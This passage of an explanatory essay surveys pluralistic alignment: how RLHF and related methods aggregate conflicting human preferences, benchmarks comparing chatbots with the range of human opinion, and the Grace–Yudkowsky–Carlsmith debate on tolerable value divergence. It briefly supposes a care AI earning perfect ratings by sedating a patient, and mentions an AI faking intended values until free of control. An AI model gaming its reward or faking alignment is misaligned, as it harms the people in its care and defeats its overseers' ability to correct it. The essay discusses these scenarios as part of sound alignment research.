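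Even if the assumption holds, the choices lose some information about how strongly people prefer an answer, because σ flattens out as the gap in value grows. With a β of 5, a person chooses the answer they prefer 92% of the time when the gap is 0.5, and doubling the gap raises this only to 99%. Suppose 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits about evenly, so the data don't show which answer is special, even though its average value is about 2.5 times that of any other. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can do better than guessing.

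Gölz and colleagues prove that, with enough possible answers, the distortion of any method that uses one comparison per person can be as high as

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

They also prove that the distortion of RLHF is more than D but at most D², provided that training can move the chatbot any distance from the original model.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for RLHF (D²) |
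|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers keep the chatbot close to the original model, and under that constraint RLHF can do much worse. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. One person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. The original chatbot almost never gives Z, and training can't change that much, so the choice is effectively between X and Y. But if raters nearly always compare X and Y with Z instead of with each other, Y beats Z slightly more often than X does, because the one person in 5,000 who values Y reliably picks it. RLHF then favors Y, although X is worth 500 times as much on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β.

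The example depends on raters mostly judging an answer that the chatbot hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does better when raters compare the chatbot's own typical answers. A 2026 follow-up by Oko and others is subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, so evidently not all researchers regard the worst case as typical.

Asking each person for more than one comparison would also help. With only one per person, an indifferent population can't be distinguished from an evenly divided one. Halpern and colleagues note that two per person can be enough to tell them apart, under fairly mild conditions. How long people take to choose may also show how much they care.

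### Near-duplicate answers

Because a Borda score is an average over comparisons, it depends on which answers raters see. Suppose they see nine wordings of A instead of one, and split evenly between any two of them. Each wording of A then has a Borda score of 51% and B has 50.5%, so A wins, although nobody's opinion has changed. Nine wordings of B would also make A win. B had led because of its comparisons with C, and in both cases the extra wordings make those a smaller share of the total.

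Chatbots easily produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of versions in a dataset may reflect the chatbot more than people's preferences. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward-model training is sensitive to near-duplicates. They propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Nine similar wordings then share roughly the weight one would have had. In a test with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

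The remedy needs a measure of similarity, and choosing one is partly a moral judgment. "He's at work" and "he's out at the moment" are nearly the same sentence, but someone who cares about honesty might call the first a lie and the second an evasion.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a model trained to predict, for any two answers, what share of people would prefer the first. The chatbot then competes against other versions of itself, and training favors the version whose answers more people would prefer. Ideally this continues until no rival's answers would win more than half the time. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that this defines alignment as never losing to a rival on average, not as maximizing some hidden utility. Researchers have proved that the final chatbot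 approaches this goal for some versions of the method, but for others they have proved it only for the average of all the chatbots produced during training.

If training can change the chatbot freely, the method produces a maximal lottery, the rule described in the last section. For the 100 people, that rule gives A every time, so the method favors majorities. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but adding near-duplicates can.

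Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is never more than D, the lowest limit any method can guarantee, however close the chatbot has to stay to the original model. This is because the trained chatbot at least ties with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average welfare. Under their model of noisy choices, it can do so only if its average welfare is at least 1/D of that rival's.

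This is a strong reason to prefer Nash learning to RLHF if the aim is to avoid disasters. But the guarantee covers only the worst case, and it becomes meaningless as choices approach perfect reliability, because D then grows without limit. The 100 people in the dementia example always choose according to their rankings, so Nash learning would give them A even when B is worth far more in total.

### Protecting the worst-off group

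A max-min rule picks whatever is best for the group that does worst. In the last section's example, A is worth 1 to each of the 55 and 0 to each of the 45, while B is worth 0.1 to each of the 55 and 1 to each of the 45. If the rule can use a lottery, it picks A 47% of the time and B 53% of the time, which is worth about 0.53 to everyone.

The lottery would be the same if the groups had 95 and 5 members. Ignoring group size protects small minorities, but it also gives each of their members much more influence than anyone else. Someone also has to decide which groups count, and the evidence on individual differences suggests that people in the same demographic group may want quite different things.

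Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a related method for chatbots that know something about their users. The algorithm keeps a lottery over answers for each group, and groups can overlap. A user in several groups gets an answer from a weighted mixture of those groups' lotteries. After each comparison, the algorithm adjusts the lotteries and weights of that user's groups. The method compares what each group gets with the best single lottery for that group, so it isn't strictly a max-min rule. With enough data, the distortion for every group is at most D, and it approaches 1, the ideal, if the group's members share a favorite answer.

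The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, whom they placed in six overlapping groups: everyone, plus groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with ratings they had held back. In a second test, they had a language model play people with different backgrounds and rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the measured distortion for whichever group did worst, averaged over many runs.

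| Method | Coffee ratings by people | Answer ratings by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random, with equal chances | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, the group-based method gave the worst-off group about 93% of the welfare it could have had, and Nash learning gave it about 78%. Picking a coffee at random was also better for the worst-off group than Nash learning, which raised average welfare at the expense of several groups. Random picking did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

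These tests are encouraging but small. The researchers never trained a chatbot, and they chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data. Much of the improvement probably comes from giving different people different things, which is easier with coffee than with a rule that must apply to everyone.

### Sets of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of models. The set should be pairwise calibrated, meaning that for any two answers, the total weight of the models that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For the 100 people, two models are enough. One ranks the answers A, B, C, with a weight of 55%, and the other ranks them B, C, A, with a weight of 45%.

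To build a set from real data, the researchers train the first model on the share of raters who chose each answer, not on majority labels. They calculate how far its choices are from those shares, train a second model on the errors, and adjust the weights. They then repeat this for each new model. The method doesn't require data on who made which choice or what group they belong to. The researchers prove that a small set can be approximately calibrated, and that leaving out models that represent extreme views needn't make its calibration much worse.

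The experiments tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, three with human ratings and one with ratings generated by other models. Error was the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. In many cases, a set of two to four models had a lower error than any single model could achieve by ranking the answers. For the 100 people, the lowest error for a single ranking is 0.135, while the set of two has an error of 0.

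That comparison understates how well single models perform, because it counts only which answer a model ranks higher. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts how evenly people will split. For the 100 people, its predictions have an error of only 0.032, though its ranking still doesn't show that 55 of them prefer A to B.

Matching how people split on every pair of options doesn't guarantee matching how they choose among three or more. Suppose half of a population ranks three options X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts Y first. In a second population, half rank them Y, X, Z and half rank them Z, X, Y. Every pair still splits evenly, but half the population puts Y first. A set calibrated on pairs could represent either population.

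A calibrated set also leaves open what the chatbot should say. The chatbot could present several answers, combine them into one statement, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights, which is a form of distribution matching. The researchers accept that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer may be better than any of these.

### Best compromise as a standard

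The same 100 people get B from a reward model trained on their individual choices, A from majority labels or Nash learning, and a mixture of the two from a max-min rule if they feel as strongly as the example above supposes. So nobody can check a developer's claim that a chatbot gives people the best compromise without knowing the aggregation rule, the answers that people compared, and how strongly they felt. With that information, the best compromise is a useful standard. Brodkey and colleagues could measure how far each method fell short because they had ratings as well as choices and had decided in advance what counted as falling short.

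Chatbots also choose between aggregation rules in conversation, often without being asked to. For *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three language models two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In 1,200 cases, half of them with real film ratings, the option with the highest total differed from the one best for the less satisfied person. When the request didn't mention who should settle this tradeoff, the models recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time. When users said they wanted to make the tradeoff themselves, the models almost never recommended one, and instead explained the alternatives and asked.

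All three models could apply either rule perfectly when told which to use. When they had to choose a rule, they differed in how often they favored the option with the highest total rating or the less satisfied person. So two people who can't agree on a film might get a different recommendation if they gave the same ratings to another chatbot.

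## Comparing deployed systems with the range of human views

Researchers compare finished chatbots' answers with surveys and panels of volunteers, because knowing how a developer combined raters' preferences isn't enough to tell how the answers compare with what people think. They disagree about what a good result would look like. A chatbot could present the whole range of reasonable views, argue for whichever view the user asks for, or give each answer as often as the public would, and meeting one of these standards can mean falling short on another.

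### Three aims and their scores

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names and defines these aims. "Overton pluralism" is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. It means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. A tester lists the reasonable answers, perhaps using a survey, and scores a reply by how many it contains.

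"Steerable pluralism" means faithfully reflecting a particular value, culture or school of thought on request. Human judges, or a reward model trained for that value, can score how faithful a reply is. "Distributional pluralism" is another name for distribution matching. To measure it, the tester gives the chatbot a survey question, works out how likely the chatbot is to pick each option, and measures how far these probabilities are from the shares of people who picked each option.

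The dementia example shows how the scores diverge. Of its 100 people, 55 want A (telling the truth) most and 45 want B (talking around the death). In the table, coverage treats A and B as the two reasonable views, and the gap is the share of replies that would have to change to match the 55–45 split.

| What the chatbot does | Users who get their first choice | Views covered by one reply | Gap from the population |
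|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggests A | 55% | 1 of 2 | 45 points |
| Suggests A 55% of the time and B 45%, at random | 50.5% | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Asks what the user could accept, then suggests A or B | 100% | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Presents both A and B | The user chooses | 2 of 2 | Not defined |

Choosing at random in proportion to the population's preferences satisfies fewer people than always suggesting A, because it often gives A to people who want B and B to people who want A. The random chatbot also has the same coverage and the same gap as the one that asks, so a test based only on overall frequencies can't distinguish them, even though the random one satisfies about half its users and the one that asks satisfies everyone.

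*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that matches a population's opinions perfectly overall but swaps the opinions of its two halves. For example, if 64% of the young and 46% of the old prefer A, and the groups are the same size, then 55% of people prefer A. A chatbot that suggested A to 46% of the young and 64% of the old would also suggest it 55% of the time.

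Presenting both answers avoids choosing between users but leaves the decision to someone who wanted help with it. It is also unclear which answers the reply should include. Nobody ranks C (the lie) first, but 45 people prefer it to the truth, so whether C counts as reasonable depends on how much support the tester requires.

### Survey answers as a target

Two datasets from 2023 made distribution matching easy to test. OpinionQA uses questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, and GlobalOpinionQA uses questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Sorensen and colleagues summarize the early results. On OpinionQA, models' answers resembled Americans' answers less after alignment training, such as RLHF, than before it. On GlobalOpinionQA, trained models gave most of the probability to a few options, while people's answers were more spread out. Researchers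 still use both datasets. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for instance, uses a version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 questions and 28,763 question-country pairs.

Sorensen and colleagues also compared several models before and after alignment training. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which for two sets of probabilities P and Q is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

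Here D(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over all the options. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and highest if they have no options in common. The table shows the average distance between each model's answers and those of people in two countries.

| Model | Americans, before training | Americans, after | Japanese, before training | Japanese, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Tulu version after training) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
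| Llama 2, 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma, 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

For comparison, Americans and Japanese people were only 0.26 apart, so every model was further from Americans than the Japanese were, even before alignment training. A model can be this far from Americans without having more foreign opinions than the Japanese. One that always gave the most common American answer would also be far from Americans by this measure, because it would lack their spread of opinion. These models are also old, and Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm which version came before alignment training.

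*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favorable explanation for the loss of variety. It examined open-ended questions and found that training mostly removed irrelevant or unhelpful material and merged the content of several of the original model's replies into one longer reply. A model that used to suggest A in one reply and B in the next might now mention both every time, so its replies would be more alike but no view would be missing. This explanation can't account for the results on multiple-choice surveys, where a model has to pick one option. It also fits poorly with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that even four replies to the same request rarely included a traditional answer.

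### How many viewpoints an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured coverage directly in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* by asking people whether chatbots' answers represented them. Their sample of 1,208 Americans was representative in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other contested subjects. For each question, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' replies represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if that group gave it an average rating of at least 4.

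On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. Suppose a reply covered only the call for stricter laws, which 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position, which 5% supported. It would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and would give the same reply 0.66.

The eight models, all from early 2025 or before, scored 0.39 on average. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints and the models typically covered a little over two. The score was only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it.

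The weighted scores averaged 0.48, and seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, the score for a reply that satisfied only the largest group. So the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people with the same view may disagree about whether a reply represents it. If so, a perfect score of 1 may be impossible, and we would need to know the highest achievable score before attributing the whole shortfall to the models.

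A reply can also seem neutral because it gives one bland, centrist answer and leaves out other views. On the political questions, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted to people in another study. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, but with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

Since surveys like this are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings. They report that the resulting rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human rankings. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, moves from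 seventh place to first. The automated version therefore needs more testing before anyone relies on it to compare models.

Coverage can also depend on what the user has revealed. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split people's written answers to subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's reply included. Replies covered fewer of these claims when the user had mentioned their own belief. If a user says she could never lie to her mother, for example, a chatbot might leave out the view that such a lie can be justified. She hasn't asked for an answer that agrees with her, and she may be the person who would gain most from hearing the other side, even though the omission could look like tailoring.

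### Taking sides on request

Tests of steerability check whether a model will argue for a view when asked. *POW* (2025) mapped political positions on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to liberal, then recorded which parts of the map each model would argue for. Most models were left-leaning and liberal by default. They would argue for more extreme versions of those views, but most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions or for liberal, economically right-wing ones. The range of positions Meta's Llama models would argue for grew with each version from Llama 2 to Llama 4, but still covered at most half the map.

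The same model may also behave differently in different roles. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), language models gave balanced answers to questions without a consensus and argued for either side in debates, but favored one side, such as vegetarianism, when judging other answers. A model's balanced replies are therefore poor evidence that it would judge impartially, which matters because many tests use models as judges.

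Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) think a well-aligned model should hold the same view however a user frames the question. To build *VAL-Bench*, they used a language model to turn Wikipedia passages about controversies into about 115,000 pairs of opposed prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are necessary and even beneficial. Another model rates how much the two replies agree, from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and they convert the average to a score from 0 to 100. Refusing both prompts counts as full agreement, and refusing only one counts as halfway between agreement and disagreement.

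| Model | Consistency score | Refused one prompt | Refused both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 69 | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 57 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before alignment training | 7 | 0.3% | 0% |

Judging by the published figures, refusals seem to explain little of the difference between models, though Gupta and colleagues attribute much of it to them. Without the pairs that included a refusal, Claude Sonnet 4 would score about 69 and GPT-5 about 26, almost the same as before. In another 15% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 answered both prompts by saying it had too little information. Even if all of those pairs got full marks, its other replies would still average about 63. The judge also scored more harshly than people did. It gave 82 to a set of pairs written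 to be fully consistent, while human judges gave the set 99, so a score of 68 is closer to the top than it looks.

It is harder to say whether consistency is desirable. In the dementia example, a chatbot that argues for A when a user asks why A is best, and for B when a user asks why B is best, would score 0. One that always argues for A would score 100, as would one that gives the same neutral reply to both. The test therefore penalizes a chatbot for being steerable. Gupta and colleagues have some reason to do this, because their prompts ask what the model believes, and a model that claims to believe both answers misleads at least one user. It could instead explain the case for each side without claiming to believe either. Gupta and colleagues also accept that a model could be perfectly consistent and still hold values that many people reject.

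### Preferred answers and people's own answers

People may prefer answers they would not write themselves. Someone who would write two blunt sentences to a stranger might still want a patient, thorough reply from a chatbot. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show that training on preferences can therefore make a model less like the people who supplied them. If a model starts by giving each answer as often as people do, training shifts it toward answers with higher scores, as the last section explained, and a higher t (harder optimization) shifts it further. The model then stops matching people, unless every answer they give has the same score.

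In the dementia example, suppose each person would suggest their own first choice. A chatbot that matches them would then suggest A 55% of the time and B 45%. A standard reward model trained on the same 100 people's choices scores B 0.53 points above A. With a t of 1, training on those scores changes the split to 42% for A and 58% for B. With a t of 5, the chatbot suggests B 92% of the time. Suggesting B more often may make the chatbot a better compromise, but its answers are no longer typical of the people whose choices trained it.

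Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction with two small models and with posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people had both written the answers and voted on them. They trained some copies on all the answers equally and others with more weight on the popular ones. Favoring popular answers made the models better at predicting people's preferences but worse at predicting new human-written answers. Predictions of new answers also got worse when unpopular answers got more weight, and when the weights were assigned at random, in all 40 attempts. The loss therefore comes from weighting the answers unequally, whichever answers get the extra weight.

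Direct preference optimization, a common training method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, had a similar effect. When the researchers first fitted a model to human answers, this method moved its replies further from human ones in all four combinations of model and dataset. Without that first step, it moved them closer in three of the four, probably because the model was still learning from human-written examples. The measurements reflect length and style as well as opinion, so they don't show that the models' values moved away from people's.

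### The developers' written rules

Developers' documents set out how chatbots should handle contested questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should be objective by default and that only an explicit instruction can override this. Users can ask for a particular point of view, within safety limits, but a model shouldn't shift toward one because of hints about what the user thinks. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules from the 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. They include requirements that models present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion and that they not help with targeted political manipulation.

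This approach combines an even-handed default with steerability. A model that followed it would argue for either side on request, so it would probably do badly on VAL-Bench. The low scores of OpenAI's models may therefore partly result from behavior the company wants. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle which tradeoffs to make, because "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". It therefore prefers public rules that people can debate, and it has changed some of them after consulting about 1,000 people.

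Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the constitution the company published in January 2026 moved away from a simple list of principles. In its announcement, Anthropic says the central ethical aim is for Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", including when there is moral uncertainty or disagreement. The company can add guidelines on specific subjects, but these should never conflict with the constitution. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. In the company's own test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about as even-handed as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic published the test so that others can check it, which is useful because the company also made one of the models tested.

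OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read, while Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude. Outsiders can check more easily whether a model followed a rule than whether it showed good judgment, but no list of rules will cover every contested question. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### Copying a population's errors and prejudices

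A chatbot that matches a population's views will copy its mistakes. If one person in five believes a false claim about vaccines, the chatbot will repeat that claim to about one in five users who ask. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a matching model would express harmful opinions as often as the public does, and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. But their definition of "reasonable" depends partly on popularity, so it would include approval of slavery wherever most people approve of it. They allow extra restrictions, such as safety rules, that could exclude this view, but someone has to choose those restrictions.

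Defenders of matching can reply that any such limit needs a justification too. Otherwise a developer could call every opinion it dislikes unreasonable and impose its own views on millions of users. Evidence can justify excluding a false claim about vaccines, but excluding a moral opinion requires a moral argument, which people may dispute as much as the opinion itself.

This is a good reason for developers to publish and defend their limits, but not to remove them. Matching without limits also assumes that each opinion should have influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it. That moral assumption is hard to defend when the opinion is that other people should be denied their rights, especially if those people weren't surveyed. Someone also has to choose which population to match. Countries differ so much on sexuality, for example, that a chatbot that matched the views of the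 whole world would match many countries poorly.

The objection doesn't apply when the purpose is to simulate people. Researchers who use a model to test a survey need it to reproduce false beliefs and prejudices, because the real respondents will have them.

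## The argument that an AI need be no closer to us than we are to each other

Tests of chatbots compare what a system says with what people think. The fourth standard is a tolerance for AI systems that have the power to act on their values. Such a system need only be no worse for a person than another human would be. The idea is attractive because people already live among others who disagree with them, and few regard this as a catastrophe.

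### Grace's argument

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. One step in that argument is that an AI system's goals will probably differ from ours, and that the result will be about as bad as an empty universe. Grace replies that people's own values probably differ somewhat too, even after unlimited reflection. Human values would then be a region in the space of possible values, not a point. If an AI's values fell within that region, she argues, the outcome would seem no worse in expectation than if other humans' values determined the long-run future.

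Grace gives two reasons to think the tolerance for misalignment is even wider. First, a person might arrive at different values depending on accidents in how they reflected, so a slightly misaligned AI could hold values that the person might have reached anyway. Second, society gets acceptable behaviour from people with terrible values, because doing harm usually isn't in their interest. She thinks incentives would probably restrain a smaller range of values in more capable beings, such as advanced AI systems, but would still restrain some.

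If Grace is right, proving that nobody can align an AI system perfectly doesn't prove that the system will be a disaster. The outcome depends on whether the distance between its values and the intended ones, which she calls d, is small enough, and nobody knows how small that is. She adds in a footnote that in some directions any distance could be too much.

To state the argument exactly, take one person, Nora. Let u(j) be the worth, by Nora's standards, of a future that j's values shape completely, where j is another person or an AI system. Nora's own ideal future is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0. A future full of suffering could be worth less than 0. With n other people, the average worth of a future under one of them is

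$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(j)$$

An AI system is within Nora's tolerance if u(AI) ≥ V.

For Grace's conclusion to hold in expectation, the AI's values have to be at least as good for Nora as a random draw from human values. An AI could share some human's values and still fail this condition. Suppose 99 of 100 other people would create a future worth 0.6 to Nora, and the last, a sadist, would create one worth −1. V, the average, is then 0.58. An AI with the sadist's values would be inside the human region but far below V.

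Even an AI that meets the condition is reassuring only if V is high. The second column of the table gives a gamble that would be exactly as good for Nora as rule by another person. The last column gives the worth of a future in which people who share Nora's values control 5% of the resources and others control the rest, assuming the worth of the parts adds up.

| V | Equally good gamble for Nora | Worth if her side keeps 5% |
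|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% chance of her ideal, 10% chance of an empty universe | 0.905 |
| 0.3 | 30% chance of her ideal, 70% chance of an empty universe | 0.335 |
| 0.01 | 1% chance of her ideal, 99% chance of an empty universe | 0.060 |

If V is 0.01, an AI that left the universe empty would miss the standard by only 0.01. Grace accepts that an AI with human-like values could be a huge loss for someone who considers their own ideal vastly better than other people's, and who had expected to control a small part of the future. She doubts that these conditions hold, and thinks that anyone who believes they do should worry about more than AI. The last column shows when her caveat matters. Losing the 5% makes almost no difference to Nora when V is 0.9, but it takes away five-sixths of what she would have had when V is 0.01.

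### Whether small errors destroy most of the value

V could be low even if people's values are similar. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He gives three examples of an AI that has almost all human values but lacks one. Without a dislike of boredom, it might repeat a single perfect experience forever. If it cared about pleasant feelings but not about what they refer to, it might feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. If it put no value on conscious experience, it might make real discoveries that no conscious being was there to enjoy.

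Yudkowsky doesn't expect AI systems to pick up the missing value on their own. He argues that human boredom is a particular product of evolution, and that most possible goal-seeking minds would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found. He admits that the full case depends on many of his earlier essays.

Grace objects that these examples remove a whole component of human values, which is a strange test of fragility. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. An AI that learned from large amounts of data would be more likely to get the proportions slightly wrong, and Grace can't think of a slight error of this kind that would be catastrophic.

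A simple formula shows how they could both be right. Suppose that a future's worth to Nora depends on the share of resources x that goes to novelty and the share 1 − x that goes to happiness:

$$W = x^{0.6}\,(1-x)^{0.4}$$

Nora would choose an x of 0.6. An AI that swapped the two exponents would choose 0.4, and she would still get 92% of the best possible worth. If it gave happiness an exponent of 0.01 and novelty 0.99, she would get 31%. If it left out happiness, it would spend everything on novelty and she would get none of it.

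If an AI's estimate of the worth of every possible future is within ε of the true worth, the future it chooses can be at most 2ε worse than the best one. The AI can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best future by at most ε.

The more worrying errors are tiny in familiar cases and enormous in unfamiliar ones. Suppose an AI system learns from relatives' ratings how to care for the mother with dementia. On every visit they rate, she looks calm when she is well, so the system learns to value her looking calm. Once it controls her medication, it could earn perfect ratings by sedating her. The comparison with faces is weaker here too. A program that generates faces imitates examples, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to imitate. If a program instead searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result usually doesn't look like a face.

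The relatives who would lie to the mother and those who would tell her the truth would both object to the sedation if they knew about it. The system is wrong about something on which the relatives hardly differ. Human disagreement can therefore show how much difference is tolerable only for the kinds of differences that people have with each other. Grace suggests that AI errors might be similar in size to those differences, because people may also learn their values largely from examples. But people also share bodies, emotions and an evolutionary history, which could prevent mistakes that an AI would make. Grace herself accepts one serious exception, which is that a system that understood its situation might fake the intended values until it was free to pursue its own, and these could be almost anything.

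### Whether the same argument condemns other people

Nothing in the argument for fragility is specific to machines. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what follows if it also applies to humans. The closest he has found to a formal argument is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone optimizes for it. Among ordinary options, those that score well by one set of values may also score well by another. But when an agent searches a vastly larger range for the best option by one set, that correlation may break down. The option it finds should then be worth about as much by the other set as a random arrangement of matter, which is close to nothing.

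This applies to any two agents with different values. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences in a simulated world, and Yudkowsky considers both futures worthless. If those friends kept their views after reflection, Yudkowsky would seem committed to treating them as equivalent to an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which is the standard example of a worthless future.

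People with much closer views could also diverge. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would pay for painkillers today. With unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might empty it of life so that nothing could suffer.

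Pessimists about AI expect its values to go astray as it reflects. They think the first AI minds will have conflicting drives, and that their final goals will depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. They also think that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values. Carlsmith points out that all of this seems true of people too. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so even people with the same outlook can want incompatible futures, like two people who each want the same $100. He accepts that humans have much more in common with each other than with AI systems, but argues that nobody has shown this is enough for reflection to bring people's values together, which is an empirical question.

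Taken to the extreme, this reasoning implies that Nora couldn't trust anyone else with the future. She couldn't even trust herself next year, since a book or a love affair might change her values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky, but he thinks the assumptions they share lead toward it unless something else prevents it.

Carlsmith also has reservations about the question itself, which asks how much we would like the universe that someone would create if they became superintelligent, reduced their motives to one consistent goal and pursued it across the galaxies. He thinks we should be wary of judging either people or AI systems this way. If we do, he expects that a great many people would create a universe far better than one full of paperclips.

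Carlsmith's argument is difficult for pessimists because small differences in values matter for human rulers as well as AIs. If such differences destroy nearly everything, V is close to 0, and an AI with human-like values is no worse than a human ruler only because rule by either is nearly worthless to Nora. But V is high if they are mostly harmless, and then a slightly misaligned AI may be fine. Anyone who believes that human rule would be good but rule by a nearly aligned AI would be terrible must think that AI systems differ from people in more harmful ways than people differ from each other. The sedation example shows that this is possible, but showing that it is likely would take evidence about the errors AI systems actually make.

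The economist Robin Hanson raises a related problem in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The values of our human descendants will change too, and the same reasoning might condemn that change. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider this change minor. They answer a similar complaint on their book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, by saying that they have "broad cosmopolitan values" but don't expect AI systems to fulfil them. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2009 that he would welcome a galactic civilization of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand. He and Grace therefore seem to disagree less about whether any difference in values is tolerable than about whether AI training is likely to stay within the tolerable range.

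### What "human values" means

The case for pessimism often assumes that people share a set of human values, that an AI without these values would be catastrophic, and that these values are such a narrow target that developers will probably miss it. It is hard to find a meaning of "human values" that makes all three claims true.

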